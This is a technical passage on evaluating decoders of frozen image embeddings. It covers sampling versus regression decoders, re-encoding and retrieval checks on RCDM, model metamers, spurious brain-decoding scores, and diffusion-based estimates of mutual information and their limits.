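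Comparing outputs across embeddings also works for regression decoders. If a pixel's variance is 100 across photographs and 64 across the outputs of an accurate regression decoder, 64 per cent of the variance is tied to the embedding. The method works for pixel values but not for attributes such as the number of cups, because the average of several pictures may not contain the average number of cups.

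Changing one attribute is even simpler with a regression decoder, because it uses no random noise and any difference between two outputs must come from the embeddings. Assran and colleagues gave their world model the same sequence of arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open, and decoded the predicted embeddings. The cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed where it was when the gripper was open. The decoder received information about the gripper only through the embeddings, so it couldn't have added this difference.

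### Why a perfect sample has twice the squared error

It may seem natural to choose the decoder whose images are closest to the originals, but this puts sampling decoders at a disadvantage. Let $x$ be the original, $\hat x$ a sample from a perfect decoder and $\mu = \mathbb E[x\mid h]$ the conditional mean. Then

$$\mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 = \mathbb E\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb E\lVert \hat x-\mu\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb E\bigl[(x-\mu)\cdot(\hat x-\mu)\bigr].$$

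Once $h$ is fixed, the original and the sample are independent and both have mean $\mu$, so the last term is zero. They also have the same distribution, so the other two terms are equal, and

$$\mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb E\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2.$$

*Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) uses these steps in a proof about image compression. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) expresses the result as a 3-decibel loss in PSNR. A perfect sampler therefore scores 3 decibels below a perfect regression decoder given the same embedding, even though the sampler shows which details are uncertain.

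In the head-angle example, the mean has a squared error of 36 and a perfect sample has an error of 72. A collapsed sampler with the right averages but a conditional variance of only 9 has an error of $36+9=45$. Squared error therefore ranks the overconfident sampler above the perfect one, a bias Remy and colleagues also warn about.

Making a decoder's outputs realistic doesn't correct the bias. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) points out that a decoder can be perfectly realistic and have a lower squared error than a perfect sampler. Its method estimates the conditional mean, then turns it into a natural-looking image. Such a decoder can be the best choice for restoring a photograph, but the variation in its outputs doesn't necessarily match the uncertainty in $h$.

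Comparing samples with each other and with the original can detect the overconfident sampler. With a perfect decoder, two samples differ from each other as much as a sample differs from the original, which is 72 in the example. With the overconfident sampler, two samples differ by only 18, while a sample and the original differ by 45. A decoder that ignores the embedding also passes this check, with 200 for both differences, so detecting it still requires the variance between embeddings.

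## Re-encoding the decoded image and retrieving its source

A quick way to check a decoder is to pass its picture through the frozen encoder again and see whether the same embedding comes back. If $h$ is the embedding of a photograph $x$, and $\hat x$ is a picture decoded from $h$, the re-encoding distance is

$$\delta = \lVert f(\hat x) - h\rVert.$$

The smaller the distance, the better the picture's re-encoding consistency. The check needs no labels, and it needs only $h$, not the photograph.

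A distance of 3 means little on its own, because one encoder's embeddings may contain much larger numbers than another's. A retrieval test avoids this problem. The tester collects many photographs, including the original, and sorts them by how close their embeddings are to $f(\hat x)$. If the original comes first, its rank is 1.

### Mean rank and mean reciprocal rank

To summarise many such tests, we can average the ranks or their reciprocals. Suppose four decoded pictures give ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 10. The mean rank is 3.5, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is

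$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{10}\right) = 0.65.$$

Both scores are 1 if every original comes first. A single very poor retrieval can dominate the mean rank but hardly affects the MRR. If the last rank were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean rank would rise to 251, while the MRR would fall only to 0.625.

Bordes and colleagues ran this test on RCDM with the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. They used a separate decoder for each of five encoders, four self-supervised and one trained with class labels:

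| Encoder | Mean rank | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

With the self-supervised encoders, the decoded image nearly always retrieved the original photograph. With the supervised encoder, the MRR was 0.69, which means the original ranked first in 38 to 69 per cent of cases.

Bordes and colleagues suggest that the supervised encoder does worse because it was trained to give photographs of the same class similar embeddings, while self-supervised training pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart. When embeddings are crowded together, a small error in the decoded picture can put its embedding closer to another photograph's than to the original's. As support, they cite their adversarial experiment, in which only the supervised encoder's embedding of a barely altered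 dog photograph decoded as a lion.

This explanation is plausible, since the rank depends on the spacing of the embeddings as well as on the decoder's error. An error of 2 gives a rank of 1 if the nearest other photograph is 10 away, but may give a rank of 5 if several photographs lie within a distance of 1. The supervised encoder's higher mean rank therefore doesn't show that its decoder is less accurate.

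### Reference distances

Bordes and colleagues also compared re-encoding distances directly. For one photograph, they measured how far its DINO embedding lay from the embeddings of:

- random validation photographs;
- random photographs of the same class;
- the closest photographs in the ImageNet training set;
- altered copies of the photograph itself, including mirrored, cropped, recoloured and greyscale versions;
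- samples decoded by RCDM.

The RCDM samples were much closer than anything else. In a second comparison, with embeddings from SimCLR's projector, the samples were again closer than any of the training photographs.

The altered copies are the most useful reference because they show what a given distance rules out. If turning the photograph grey moves its embedding farther than the samples' re-encoding distance, the samples can't differ from the photograph only by having lost their colour. Likewise, if repainting the dog's collar moves the embedding by 5, a sample with a re-encoding distance of 1 can't differ from the original only in the colour of its collar. But if the repainting moves the embedding by only 0.2, a sample at that distance can easily have the wrong collar colour.

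### Why a consistent picture can still be wrong

A perfect sampling decoder always passes the re-encoding check, because it draws only images that the encoder maps to $h$. If its samples re-encode far from $h$, something is wrong with the decoder. A regression decoder, however, can fail the check even when it computes the correct average, because the average of many images with the same embedding may have a different embedding.

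Passing is much weaker evidence, because every image in the preimage set passes. If an encoder stores only the category of a fruit, a yellow banana decoded from the embedding of a green one has a re-encoding distance of zero. So would a blue banana, as long as the encoder still classified it as a banana. A decoder can therefore invent any detail the encoder ignores without increasing the re-encoding distance.

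To study the separate question of how much an encoder ignores, researchers have constructed very different images with matching features. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The first 1,000 numbers are the class scores, which alone determine the predicted class. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first.

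The classifier was no worse than ordinary ones of its time, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent compared with 30.4 per cent for ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards, by searching for images with nearly matching scores. They attribute the failure partly to the standard training loss, which rewards a classifier for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on the label.

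If someone used these 1,000 class scores as an embedding, a picture of a completely different object could have perfect re-encoding consistency. The 2,048-number embeddings that RCDM decodes come from an earlier layer. Images that match at that layer also match at every later one, so an embedding's preimage set can't be larger than that of the class scores it produces.

### Model metamers

The same problem occurs in earlier layers and in self-supervised encoders. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied model metamers, which are images with nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some layer of a network. They began with random noise and adjusted it step by step until its activations matched the photograph's. They counted this as a match only if the two sets of activations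 were far more alike, on three measures, than those of random pairs of training images.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers usually looked like the original photograph, but people recognised those from the latest layers at rates little better than chance. Many of these looked like noise, although the networks still classified them correctly. The result was similar for several self-supervised networks, including a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a kind of encoder also used in the RCDM tests.

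A re-encoding check based on late-layer features could therefore accept an image that looks like noise. RCDM avoids such images because it was trained on photographs. The metamers show that the check can fail, but not how often it fails on a decoder's output. For a decoder, the relevant measure is how much the natural images in the preimage set differ from each other.

Feather and colleagues avoided any model of natural images, because such a model can make a network's metamers look more sensible. When they added a penalty for rough textures, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than natural photographs. If a decoded picture is recognisable and consistent with its embedding, some of what makes it recognisable may likewise come from the prior.

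Human judges also overlook differences, so they don't solve the problem. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates scenes from features of the encoder DINOv2. The model receives detailed features for the places where a viewer looked and blurred ones for the rest of the scene. Participants who compared generated scenes with the originals judged some pairs to be the same, even when the detailed features came from randomly chosen places. A judgment of "same" therefore can't establish that the features determined every detail.

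Making an encoder more robust has mixed effects. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers more easily if it had been trained on adversarial examples. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training a classifier to ignore small pixel changes can make it miss small changes that alter the true class. Feather and colleagues started from noise, whereas Jacobsen started from small changes to real images, so the two experiments test different things. A robust encoder might therefore have recognisable metamers and still miss a change in a collar's colour.

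### Samplers that optimise the re-encoding distance

RCDM's training loss measures errors in the estimated noise, not the re-encoding distance, so the check is independent of the training. This isn't true of every method. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, for example, steers Stable Diffusion during sampling to bring the image's embedding closer to the target, so a small re-encoding distance mainly shows that the steering worked.

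Steering could also reduce the embedding's distance to $h$ without making the picture more faithful, because a sampler that follows the encoder's gradients might add an invisible pattern, like the one that turned the dog into a lion. Recompressing or slightly blurring the picture before re-encoding it would help detect this, since such patterns are often fragile.

### How many bits retrieval can show

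If a decoded picture always identifies its source among $K$ equally likely photographs, it carries at least $\log_2 K$ bits about which photograph it came from. The test can't show more than that, however detailed the picture is. For 50,000 photographs the limit is 15.6 bits, enough to answer 15 independent yes-or-no questions with equally likely answers. Showing 100 bits would take about $10^{30}$ photographs. Other ways of estimating information also have limits, some set by the sample size.

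An imperfect retrieval score also gives a lower bound. Once we know the decoded picture, the only remaining uncertainty about its source is the source's position in the sorted list. For a given mean rank $m$, we can calculate the largest possible entropy of that position, and subtracting it from the limit gives

$$I(x;\hat x) \ge \log_2 K - \log_2 m - (m-1)\log_2\frac{m}{m-1}.$$

For RCDM's SimCLR decoder, with a mean rank of 1.16, the bound is 14.9 bits. For the supervised encoder it is 11.8 bits.

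Much of this information could be about the class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 validation photographs each, so knowing the class provides 10.0 of the 15.6 bits, and identifying the photograph within it provides the other 5.6. If a decoded picture revealed only the class, the original would be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 50, with a mean of 25.5. Even the supervised encoder did much better, so its decoded pictures must carry at least 1.8 bits beyond the class.

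The retrieval score doesn't show what the extra bits describe. They might describe the dog's pose, or only the brightness of the background. We already know that the embeddings contain enough information to identify their photographs, because each photograph normally has its own embedding. Retrieval shows that the decoder has carried this information into the picture in a form the encoder can recover.

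### Identification scores from category information alone

Many studies use an easier test called pairwise identification, in which the decoded picture only has to be closer to its original than to one other photograph. A picture that reveals only the category can score very well. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, show this with a simple formula. Suppose the test photographs fall into $k$ equally common categories. If the other photograph comes from the same category, the decoder can only guess and is right half the time. If it comes from a different category, the decoder is right with probability $q$. The expected score is

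$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q.$$

With two perfectly separated categories ($q=1$), the score is 75 per cent, although the picture carries just 1 bit of information. With 40 categories it is 98.8 per cent, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be 99.95 per cent. A decoder can therefore get a high pairwise score while inventing everything except the category.

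Shirakawa and colleagues found that this mattered in practice for systems such as Brain-Diffuser, which use linear regression to estimate a photograph's features from a brain scan. The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a widely used collection, fell into about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the same groups appeared in the training and test sets.

The researchers removed each group in turn from the training data and tested the regression on photographs from that group. In many cases, the estimated features were never closest to the right group, not even by chance. Yet the pairwise scores for many groups stayed above 50 per cent, because a pairwise test needs only relative similarity. For example, if a system turns every wolf into a dog, the result still resembles a wolf more than it resembles a teapot.

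The results were very different in a harder test, in which Shirakawa and colleagues compared the estimated features with the true features of the test photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. With CLIP features, the test photograph was the closest match in almost none of the trials. Features from the middle layers of VGG19, an older image classifier, did moderately well. The researchers conclude that the realistic pictures produced by recent systems come largely from recognising a familiar category and letting the image generator invent the rest.

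A frozen image encoder gives the decoder an exact embedding, without the errors that come from estimating features from a noisy scan. Similar errors can arise when a world model predicts the embedding. The formula applies in both cases because it depends only on the test photographs and on what the decoded picture reveals.

### Choosing harder distractors

One fix is to choose all the candidates from one category. If a decoded image is matched to its source among 50 photographs of golden retrievers, the breed can't explain the result, but other differences may, such as whether the dog is on grass or on a sofa. A test of whether a particular detail reached the decoded image should use candidates that differ only in that detail.

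We could test the collar by repainting it, as in the earlier editing test, and using the red and blue versions as the two candidates. We would decode both embeddings and check which version each decoded image matches. If the embedding doesn't encode the collar's colour, the average score will be 50 per cent, even if nearly all dogs of that breed wear red. A perfect score over many such pairs shows only 1 bit of information, but that bit is about the collar.

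We need to decode both versions, because a decoder that always drew red collars would get a perfect score on the red original alone. We also can't use the original encoder to decide which version a decoded picture matches, because an encoder that ignores collars would give both versions the same embedding.

### Using a second encoder

A second encoder $g$ can detect details that the first encoder $f$ does not encode. We compare $g(\hat x)$ with $g(x)$, which requires the original photograph $x$. If $f$ encodes only the category of a fruit but $g$ also encodes its colour, the comparison will reveal that the decoder has turned a green banana yellow.

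Feather and colleagues provide some evidence that using a different network adds information. They tested each network's metamers on all the others, which generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 or of the self-supervised networks. Much of what one network ignores is therefore specific to that network. However, most of these metamers looked unnatural, so the experiment doesn't show how well a second encoder detects a wrong detail in a realistic picture.

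*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) creates images that match a photograph in several networks at once. The images looked natural for groups of both convolutional networks and robust transformers, but while people could recognise what the convolutional networks' images showed, they often couldn't recognise the transformers' images. Adding more encoders of the same type may therefore leave shared blind spots. It seems safer to choose a second encoder with a different architecture and training method, and to check first that it responds to the detail in question.

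Agreement with the second encoder still doesn't prove that the first one encoded the detail. The decoder may have inferred it, so the score needs a baseline, such as one computed from the embeddings of other images in the same category.

Even a good decoder can produce samples on which $f$ and $g$ disagree. If $f$ doesn't encode colour, a perfect sampling decoder must sometimes produce the wrong colour. The distance measured by $g$ therefore reflects both the decoder's errors and the variety of images that share the embedding $h$. The most direct conclusion from a disagreement is that $f$'s embedding didn't force the decoder to get every detail right.

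### Searching the training set for copies

A decoder might also pass by reproducing a training photograph very similar to the original, including details that the embedding doesn't determine. We can check for this by searching the training set for the images closest to each decoded picture.

Bordes and colleagues did this for samples decoded from DINO's backbone and projector embeddings, and found that the samples were new images, not copies of training photographs. The reference distances support this, because a decoder that returned the closest training photograph would have a re-encoding distance equal to that photograph's distance from $h$, and the RCDM samples were closer to $h$ than that.

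Neither result rules out that the decoder copied part of a training image. Bordes and colleagues searched in the encoder's embedding space, where details that the encoder ignores have no effect. If the encoder ignored backgrounds, a decoder could copy the background of a training image behind a dog in a new pose, and the search might not return that image. Searching with a different similarity measure, and for parts of the image as well as the whole, would make the test more sensitive.

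Searching the training set for images that resemble the original is also useful. If there is a close match, the system could have produced a convincing result by copying it, so the result is weak evidence of decoding. Shirakawa and colleagues ran this search with DreamSim, the learned similarity measure used in *BrainBits*. For test photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, they found training photographs with the same subject and much the same layout. For a second dataset, whose designers had kept the training and test categories separate, the closest training photographs looked substantially different. The two systems they tested, which generate pictures with the help of text features, did much worse on the second dataset. These systems produced realistic scenes even when the original was a simple geometric shape.

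The search is harder for decoders built on large pretrained generators, because their training data may include published test images. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest testing such systems on images that aren't publicly available online. For a frozen encoder, newly taken photographs would serve the same purpose.

### How far an embedding can move before the picture changes

A re-encoding distance would be easier to interpret if we knew how far an embedding can move before the picture changes. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) measured this by adding noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and trying to recover the photographs.

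They measured the shift by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy features. It is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. To recover a photograph, they searched for an image whose features were as close as possible to the noisy ones. They counted the recovery as accurate if the result was within a correlation distance of 0.1 from the original pixels. The representation size is the largest shift from which an accurate recovery is still possible:

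| Where they added the noise | Average representation size |
|---|---|
| Pixels, with no encoder | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first block | 0.81 |
| VGG19, second block | 0.78 |
| VGG19, third block | 0.73 |
| VGG19, fourth block | 0.40 |
| VGG19, fifth block | 0.11 |

In the early layers, the photograph can be recovered despite a surprising amount of noise. A shift of 0.7 requires noise about three times as large as the natural variation in the features. Onoo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, and in the lower layers of CLIP. In the deepest VGG19 block, even a small shift usually prevented accurate recovery, and some photographs may not have been accurately recoverable even without noise.

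The recovery method used an untrained network to favour smooth, image-like results. Onoo and colleagues avoided pretrained image generators, whose training data could have influenced the recovered pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues could recover photographs reasonably well from about the 11th of VGG19's 19 layers when they searched over pixels alone, from the 13th with an untrained network, and from the 15th with a pretrained generator. The pretrained generator may have helped the search find the right image among many unnatural ones with similar features, or it may have filled in details that the features no longer contained.

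Onoo and colleagues attribute the tolerance to noise to redundancy. A layer can have far more numbers than are needed to describe an image, so the features of real images occupy only a small part of the available space. Random noise mostly moves a feature vector out of that part, to a point that no image would produce. Among real images, the original may still have the features closest to that point.

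The results therefore don't justify treating a re-encoding distance of 0.7 as a pass. A decoded picture is an actual image, so its embedding doesn't differ from $h$ by random noise of this kind. Two real photographs whose features are 0.7 apart can show completely different things.

The results do apply when $h$ is a prediction, as in a world model. Suppose noise shifts a predicted embedding 0.7 away from the correct one, but the decoder still draws exactly the right picture. Re-encoding the picture gives the correct embedding, which is 0.7 away from the prediction, so the picture appears to fail the check. If the true video frame is available, comparing its embedding with the decoded picture's avoids this false alarm. This comparison should be reported alongside the prediction's error, because an accurate picture can hide a large error in the embedding it came from.

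## Estimating how many bits the embedding supplies

Retrieval among $K$ photographs can show at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so measuring everything an embedding supplies requires estimating the mutual information $I(x;h)$ in another way. Compared with looking at pictures, this estimate has the advantage of including weak effects and details that nobody named in advance. In the earlier example, where a red collar appears in either 70 or 30 per cent of samples depending on the embedding, the embedding supplies 0.12 bits about the colour, although a viewer might notice nothing. We can also use the estimate to compare two encoders, or two layers of one encoder, on the same photographs.

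The total number of bits doesn't show what they describe. Twenty bits could specify a dog's breed and pose, or the exact pattern of light on a patch of grass. Because nearly every photograph has its own embedding, the exact mutual information between image and embedding may not measure the encoder's quality. A useful estimate therefore has to be made for a specified noise level or kind of decoder.

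### Half the area between two error curves

A diffusion decoder estimates noise more accurately if it has other information about the picture. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) use this improvement to measure information, building on a 2005 theorem by Guo, Shamai and Verdú.

Let $z_\gamma = x + \varepsilon/\sqrt{\gamma}$ be a noisy copy of the image, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. A larger $\gamma$ means less noise. Let $\text{mmse}_x(\gamma)$ be the mean squared error of the best possible denoiser that receives only the noisy copy, and $\text{mmse}_{x\mid h}(\gamma)$ the error of the best one that also receives the embedding. By the theorem, information about the image grows with $\gamma$ at half the rate of the remaining error:

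$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}I(x;z_\gamma) = \tfrac12\,\text{mmse}_x(\gamma), \qquad \frac{d}{d\gamma}I(x;z_\gamma\mid h) = \tfrac12\,\text{mmse}_{x\mid h}(\gamma).$$

At $\gamma=0$ the copy is pure noise and both quantities are zero. Subtracting the second equation from the first and adding up the differences from 0 to $\gamma$ gives

$$\frac12\int_0^{\gamma}\bigl[\text{mmse}_x(s)-\text{mmse}_{x\mid h}(s)\bigr]ds = I(x;z_\gamma)-I(x;z_\gamma\mid h) = I(z_\gamma;h).$$

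The last step holds because the added noise has nothing to do with the embedding. What the noisy copy reveals about the image therefore splits into a part that the embedding also supplies and a part that is still new to someone who has the embedding. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, $z_\gamma$ becomes the clean image, so

$$I(x;h) = \frac12\int_0^{\infty}\bigl[\text{mmse}_x(\gamma)-\text{mmse}_{x\mid h}(\gamma)\bigr]d\gamma.$$

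The mutual information is half the area between the two error curves. The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

In the earlier example, a pixel's value has a variance of 100 across photographs and 36 among those with the same embedding. If both distributions are Gaussian, the two errors are $100/(1+100\gamma)$ and $36/(1+36\gamma)$.

| $\gamma$ | Standard deviation of the noise | Error without $h$ | Error with $h$ | Bits accumulated so far |
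|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 50 | 26.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |

The total is $\tfrac12\log_2(100/36) = 0.74$ bits, which agrees with the direct calculation for the head angle. Most of it comes from noise levels about as large as the variation in the pixel. At high noise levels the gap between the curves is wide, but these levels cover only a narrow range of $\gamma$. At low noise levels the noisy copy already shows the pixel's value, so the embedding adds little.

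### How MMG trains and tests the estimator

Yu, Shi and colleagues train one network to denoise with and without the second variable, here the embedding, by using null conditioning in half of the training steps. They then measure both errors at many noise levels and add up the differences. The difference is often large in only a narrow range of noise levels, so an adaptive version first trains a preliminary model to find that range and concentrates the measurements there.

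A second version uses another expression for the gap. For the best possible denoisers, the reduction in error equals the average squared distance between their two outputs:

$$\text{mmse}_x(\gamma)-\text{mmse}_{x\mid h}(\gamma) = \mathbb E\,\lVert \hat x(z_\gamma,h)-\hat x(z_\gamma)\rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side can't be negative, and estimates of it fluctuate less than the difference between two large errors does.

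The main test was a benchmark of 40 artificial datasets with known mutual information, from about 0.2 to 1.7 nats. The version with both improvements succeeded on 39 of the 40, compared with 35 for MINDE, an earlier diffusion-based estimator. The version that subtracts the errors did poorly on distributions with frequent extreme values. On one, the true value was 0.45, but its estimates averaged 0.77 with a standard deviation of 1.06.

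In further tests with values between 10 and 15, the squared-distance version was too low because real networks smooth their predictions, which makes their outputs closer together than the ideal ones. Subtracting the errors was more accurate. On one dataset with a true value of 9.90, the better of two reported estimates was 8.08.

The true value is unknown for images, so the researchers checked whether MMG's estimates were consistent with each other. Using handwritten digits from MNIST, they estimated how much the top rows of a digit reveal about the whole. The estimate should rise as more rows become visible, stay the same when rows already included are repeated, and double for two independent digits. MMG passed all three tests, but so would an estimator that always returned half the true value, because the tests only compare estimates with each other. The researchers also compressed the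 digits with an autoencoder before making the estimates. These tests don't show how MMG would perform on photographs whose embeddings supply hundreds or thousands of bits.

### Maps of where the embedding helps

Squared error is a sum over pixels, so the area between the curves is too. For one photograph, Kong and colleagues assign to pixel $j$ the amount

$$i_j(x;h) = \frac12\int_0^\infty \mathbb E_\varepsilon\Bigl[\bigl(x-\hat x(z_\gamma)\bigr)_j^2-\bigl(x-\hat x(z_\gamma,h)\bigr)_j^2\Bigr]d\gamma.$$

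If the embedding improves the denoising of a region, it contains some information about what is there. If the collar is dark on a map of these improvements, either the embedding contains no information about the collar or the denoiser can't use it.

Inferred details also raise the map's values. To exclude details that follow from a known context $c$, such as the breed, we can give $c$ to both denoisers and plot $i_j(x;h\mid c)$. The sum of these values over all pixels, averaged over photographs, is the conditional information $I(x;h\mid c)$.

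The division of bits among pixels also isn't unique. When the denoiser estimates one pixel of the collar, it can use the noisy pixels around it, so that pixel's share depends on how much its neighbours already reveal about it. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate information unique to one pixel from information that several pixels share.

They used captions instead of image embeddings and took their denoiser from Stable Diffusion. In one experiment, the system had to pick a photograph's true caption out of versions with the words rearranged, and it chose the caption with the highest estimated information. On captions about relations between objects, it was right 69.1 per cent of the time. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images and text directly, scored 51.4 per cent, and an earlier method based on Stable Diffusion's denoising error scored 50.0 per cent. The improvement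 over the earlier method probably comes from the squared-distance form, which fluctuates less, or from how the new method weights the noise levels. It can't come from subtracting the error without a caption, since that error is the same for every candidate caption.

Another experiment used the information maps to find objects named in the captions. The maps overlapped with the true outlines by about 33 per cent, slightly less than the model's attention maps at about 35 per cent. Combining the two gave almost 43 per cent. The information maps often highlighted the most distinctive parts of an object, such as an animal's face, and sometimes something outside it, such as an aeroplane's vapour trail. A map from an image embedding should likewise not be read as an outline of what the encoder used.

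The most relevant experiment removed a word from the caption and regenerated the photograph from the same noise. If the word had low conditional information, the picture hardly changed. For example, removing "bed" from the caption of a woman in a hospital had almost no effect, because the other words already suggested a bed. Attention maps predicted the overall size of the change much less well than conditional information did. Removing a word with high conditional information sometimes changed the whole picture, not only the region the map had highlighted.

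### Negative values for single photographs

The sum of the pixel shares for one photograph is

$$i(x;h) = \log p(x\mid h)-\log p(x),$$

which is negative if the embedding makes the true image less likely, as with the colour of the green banana.

The squared-distance form replaces this with a value that is never negative. Both forms have the same average, but they can give completely different values for a single photograph. Suppose the pixel from the earlier example has a mean of 0 across all photographs, and one photograph's embedding predicts a value of 8, with a standard deviation of 6.

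| True pixel value | Reduction in error | Squared distance between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8, as predicted | 1.20 bits | 0.58 bits |
| −4, far from the prediction | −2.03 bits | 2.02 bits |

When the prediction is badly wrong, the reduction in error is strongly negative, and the squared distance is larger than when the prediction is right. The squared distance measures how much the embedding changes the denoiser's output, not whether the change brings it closer to the original. Kong and colleagues generally prefer the squared distance because it is less noisy, and it works for finding the regions that the embedding affects. Finding where the embedding misleads the decoder requires the reduction in error, averaged over many draws of noise.

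### From captions to image embeddings

The method needs several changes before it can measure an image embedding. The denoiser has to be trained to work both with $h$ and without it. RCDM has no placeholder for a missing $h$, so it would need to be retrained with one or paired with a second, unconditional model. The measurements with and without $h$ should both use the ordinary denoising outputs, without guidance, on photographs that the decoder was not trained on.

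Stable Diffusion also denoises a smaller grid of numbers from an autoencoder instead of pixels, and Kong and colleagues enlarged their maps from that grid. Detail that the autoencoder discards can't contribute to the total, so denoising the pixels themselves is better if fine detail matters.

The range of noise levels also needs more care. Kong and colleagues found that very high and very low noise levels contributed almost nothing for captions, so they could omit those levels. But an embedding computed directly from the pixels may fix some pixel values very precisely, and the area can then keep growing as the noise shrinks. One can instead stop at a stated $\gamma$, for instance where the noise is too weak to see, and report $I(z_\gamma;h)$, the information about a slightly noisy copy, which is finite.

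### Why the estimate is not a bound

Real denoisers make larger errors than the best possible ones. If the excess error is $\delta_\varnothing(\gamma)$ without the embedding and $\delta_h(\gamma)$ with it, the estimate becomes

$$\hat I = I(x;h)+\frac12\int_0^\infty\bigl[\delta_\varnothing(\gamma)-\delta_h(\gamma)\bigr]d\gamma.$$

A poor unconditional denoiser makes the embedding look more informative than it is, and a poor conditional one makes it look less informative. Suppose the excess error amounts to 0.30 bits without the embedding and 0.10 bits with it. The estimate for the pixel then rises from 0.74 to 0.94 bits, and the estimate for an embedding with no information is 0.20 bits. If the two errors are swapped, the pixel's estimate falls to 0.54 bits. Both the MMG paper and Kong and colleagues state that their estimates are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds.

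Null conditioning usually takes up only a small share of the training steps, so the unconditional predictions may be less well trained than the conditional ones, which would push the estimate up. MMG splits the steps evenly, which seems safer. A useful control is to randomly assign the embeddings to the wrong photographs and retrain. The true information is then zero, so a clearly positive estimate on new photographs indicates a bias.

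Generative models that assign a probability to each image have the same problem. Let $q(x\mid h)$ and $q(x)$ be two learned models of the true distributions. The difference between their average log-likelihoods is

$$\mathbb E[\log q(x\mid h)]-\mathbb E[\log q(x)] = I(x;h)-\mathbb E_h\bigl[D\bigl(p(x\mid h)\,\Vert\,q(x\mid h)\bigr)\bigr]+D\bigl(p(x)\,\Vert\,q(x)\bigr),$$

where the divergence $D$ measures how far a model is from the truth and is never negative. The two models' errors again have opposite signs.

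We can get a true lower bound by replacing the second model with the actual entropy of images, $H(x)$:

$$I(x;h)\ge \mathbb E[\log q(x\mid h)]+H(x).$$

Now only the conditional model can be wrong, and its errors only lower the result. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain that this bound usually can't be computed because the entropy of the data is unknown, as it is for photographs. They add that one can still compare how much information two variables carry about the same data, since the unknown entropy is the same in both cases. For two encoders, that means comparing $\mathbb E[\log q(x\mid h)]$ on the same photographs. But the encoder with the higher score may just have the better decoder, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the difference in information.

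We can avoid this problem by measuring one attribute whose entropy we know. If half of the dogs in a collection wear red collars and half wear blue, the collar colour has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a classifier predicts the colour from the embeddings of new photographs with an average log loss of 0.4 bits. The embedding then supplies at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits about the colour, apart from sampling error. A classifier with a lower loss would raise this lower bound.

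### The most that a sample can certify

For whole images, the number of photographs also limits what anyone can prove. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider every method that takes $N$ pairs of observations and returns a lower bound. They require the bound to be correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the population. They prove that for $N\ge 50$, the result will be no more than

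$$2\ln N+5 \text{ nats}$$

at least 96 per cent of the time. For 50,000 photographs this is 38 bits, and for a million it is 47. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion photographs.

The proof works because we can't tell from a sample whether the photographs come from an endless supply or a very large pool. If we draw 50,000 photographs at random from a pool of 250 billion, we have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of drawing the same one twice. Without a repeat, the sample looks like one from an endless supply. But identifying one photograph among 250 billion takes at most 38 bits, so no embedding could supply more than that about which one we drew. A method that has to be correct for every population must allow for such a pool.

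McAllester and Stratos also show how the limit affects one popular bound, named after Donsker and Varadhan. It uses a function $s(x,h)$ that scores how well an image and an embedding fit together:

$$I(x;h)\ge \mathbb E_{\text{matched}}[s]-\ln\mathbb E_{\text{mismatched}}[e^{s}].$$

The exponential gives very large weight to rare mismatched pairs that happen to fit well. The sample may contain none of these pairs, which would make the second term too small and the estimate too large. Song and Ermon (2020) show in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that under some conditions the variance of such estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

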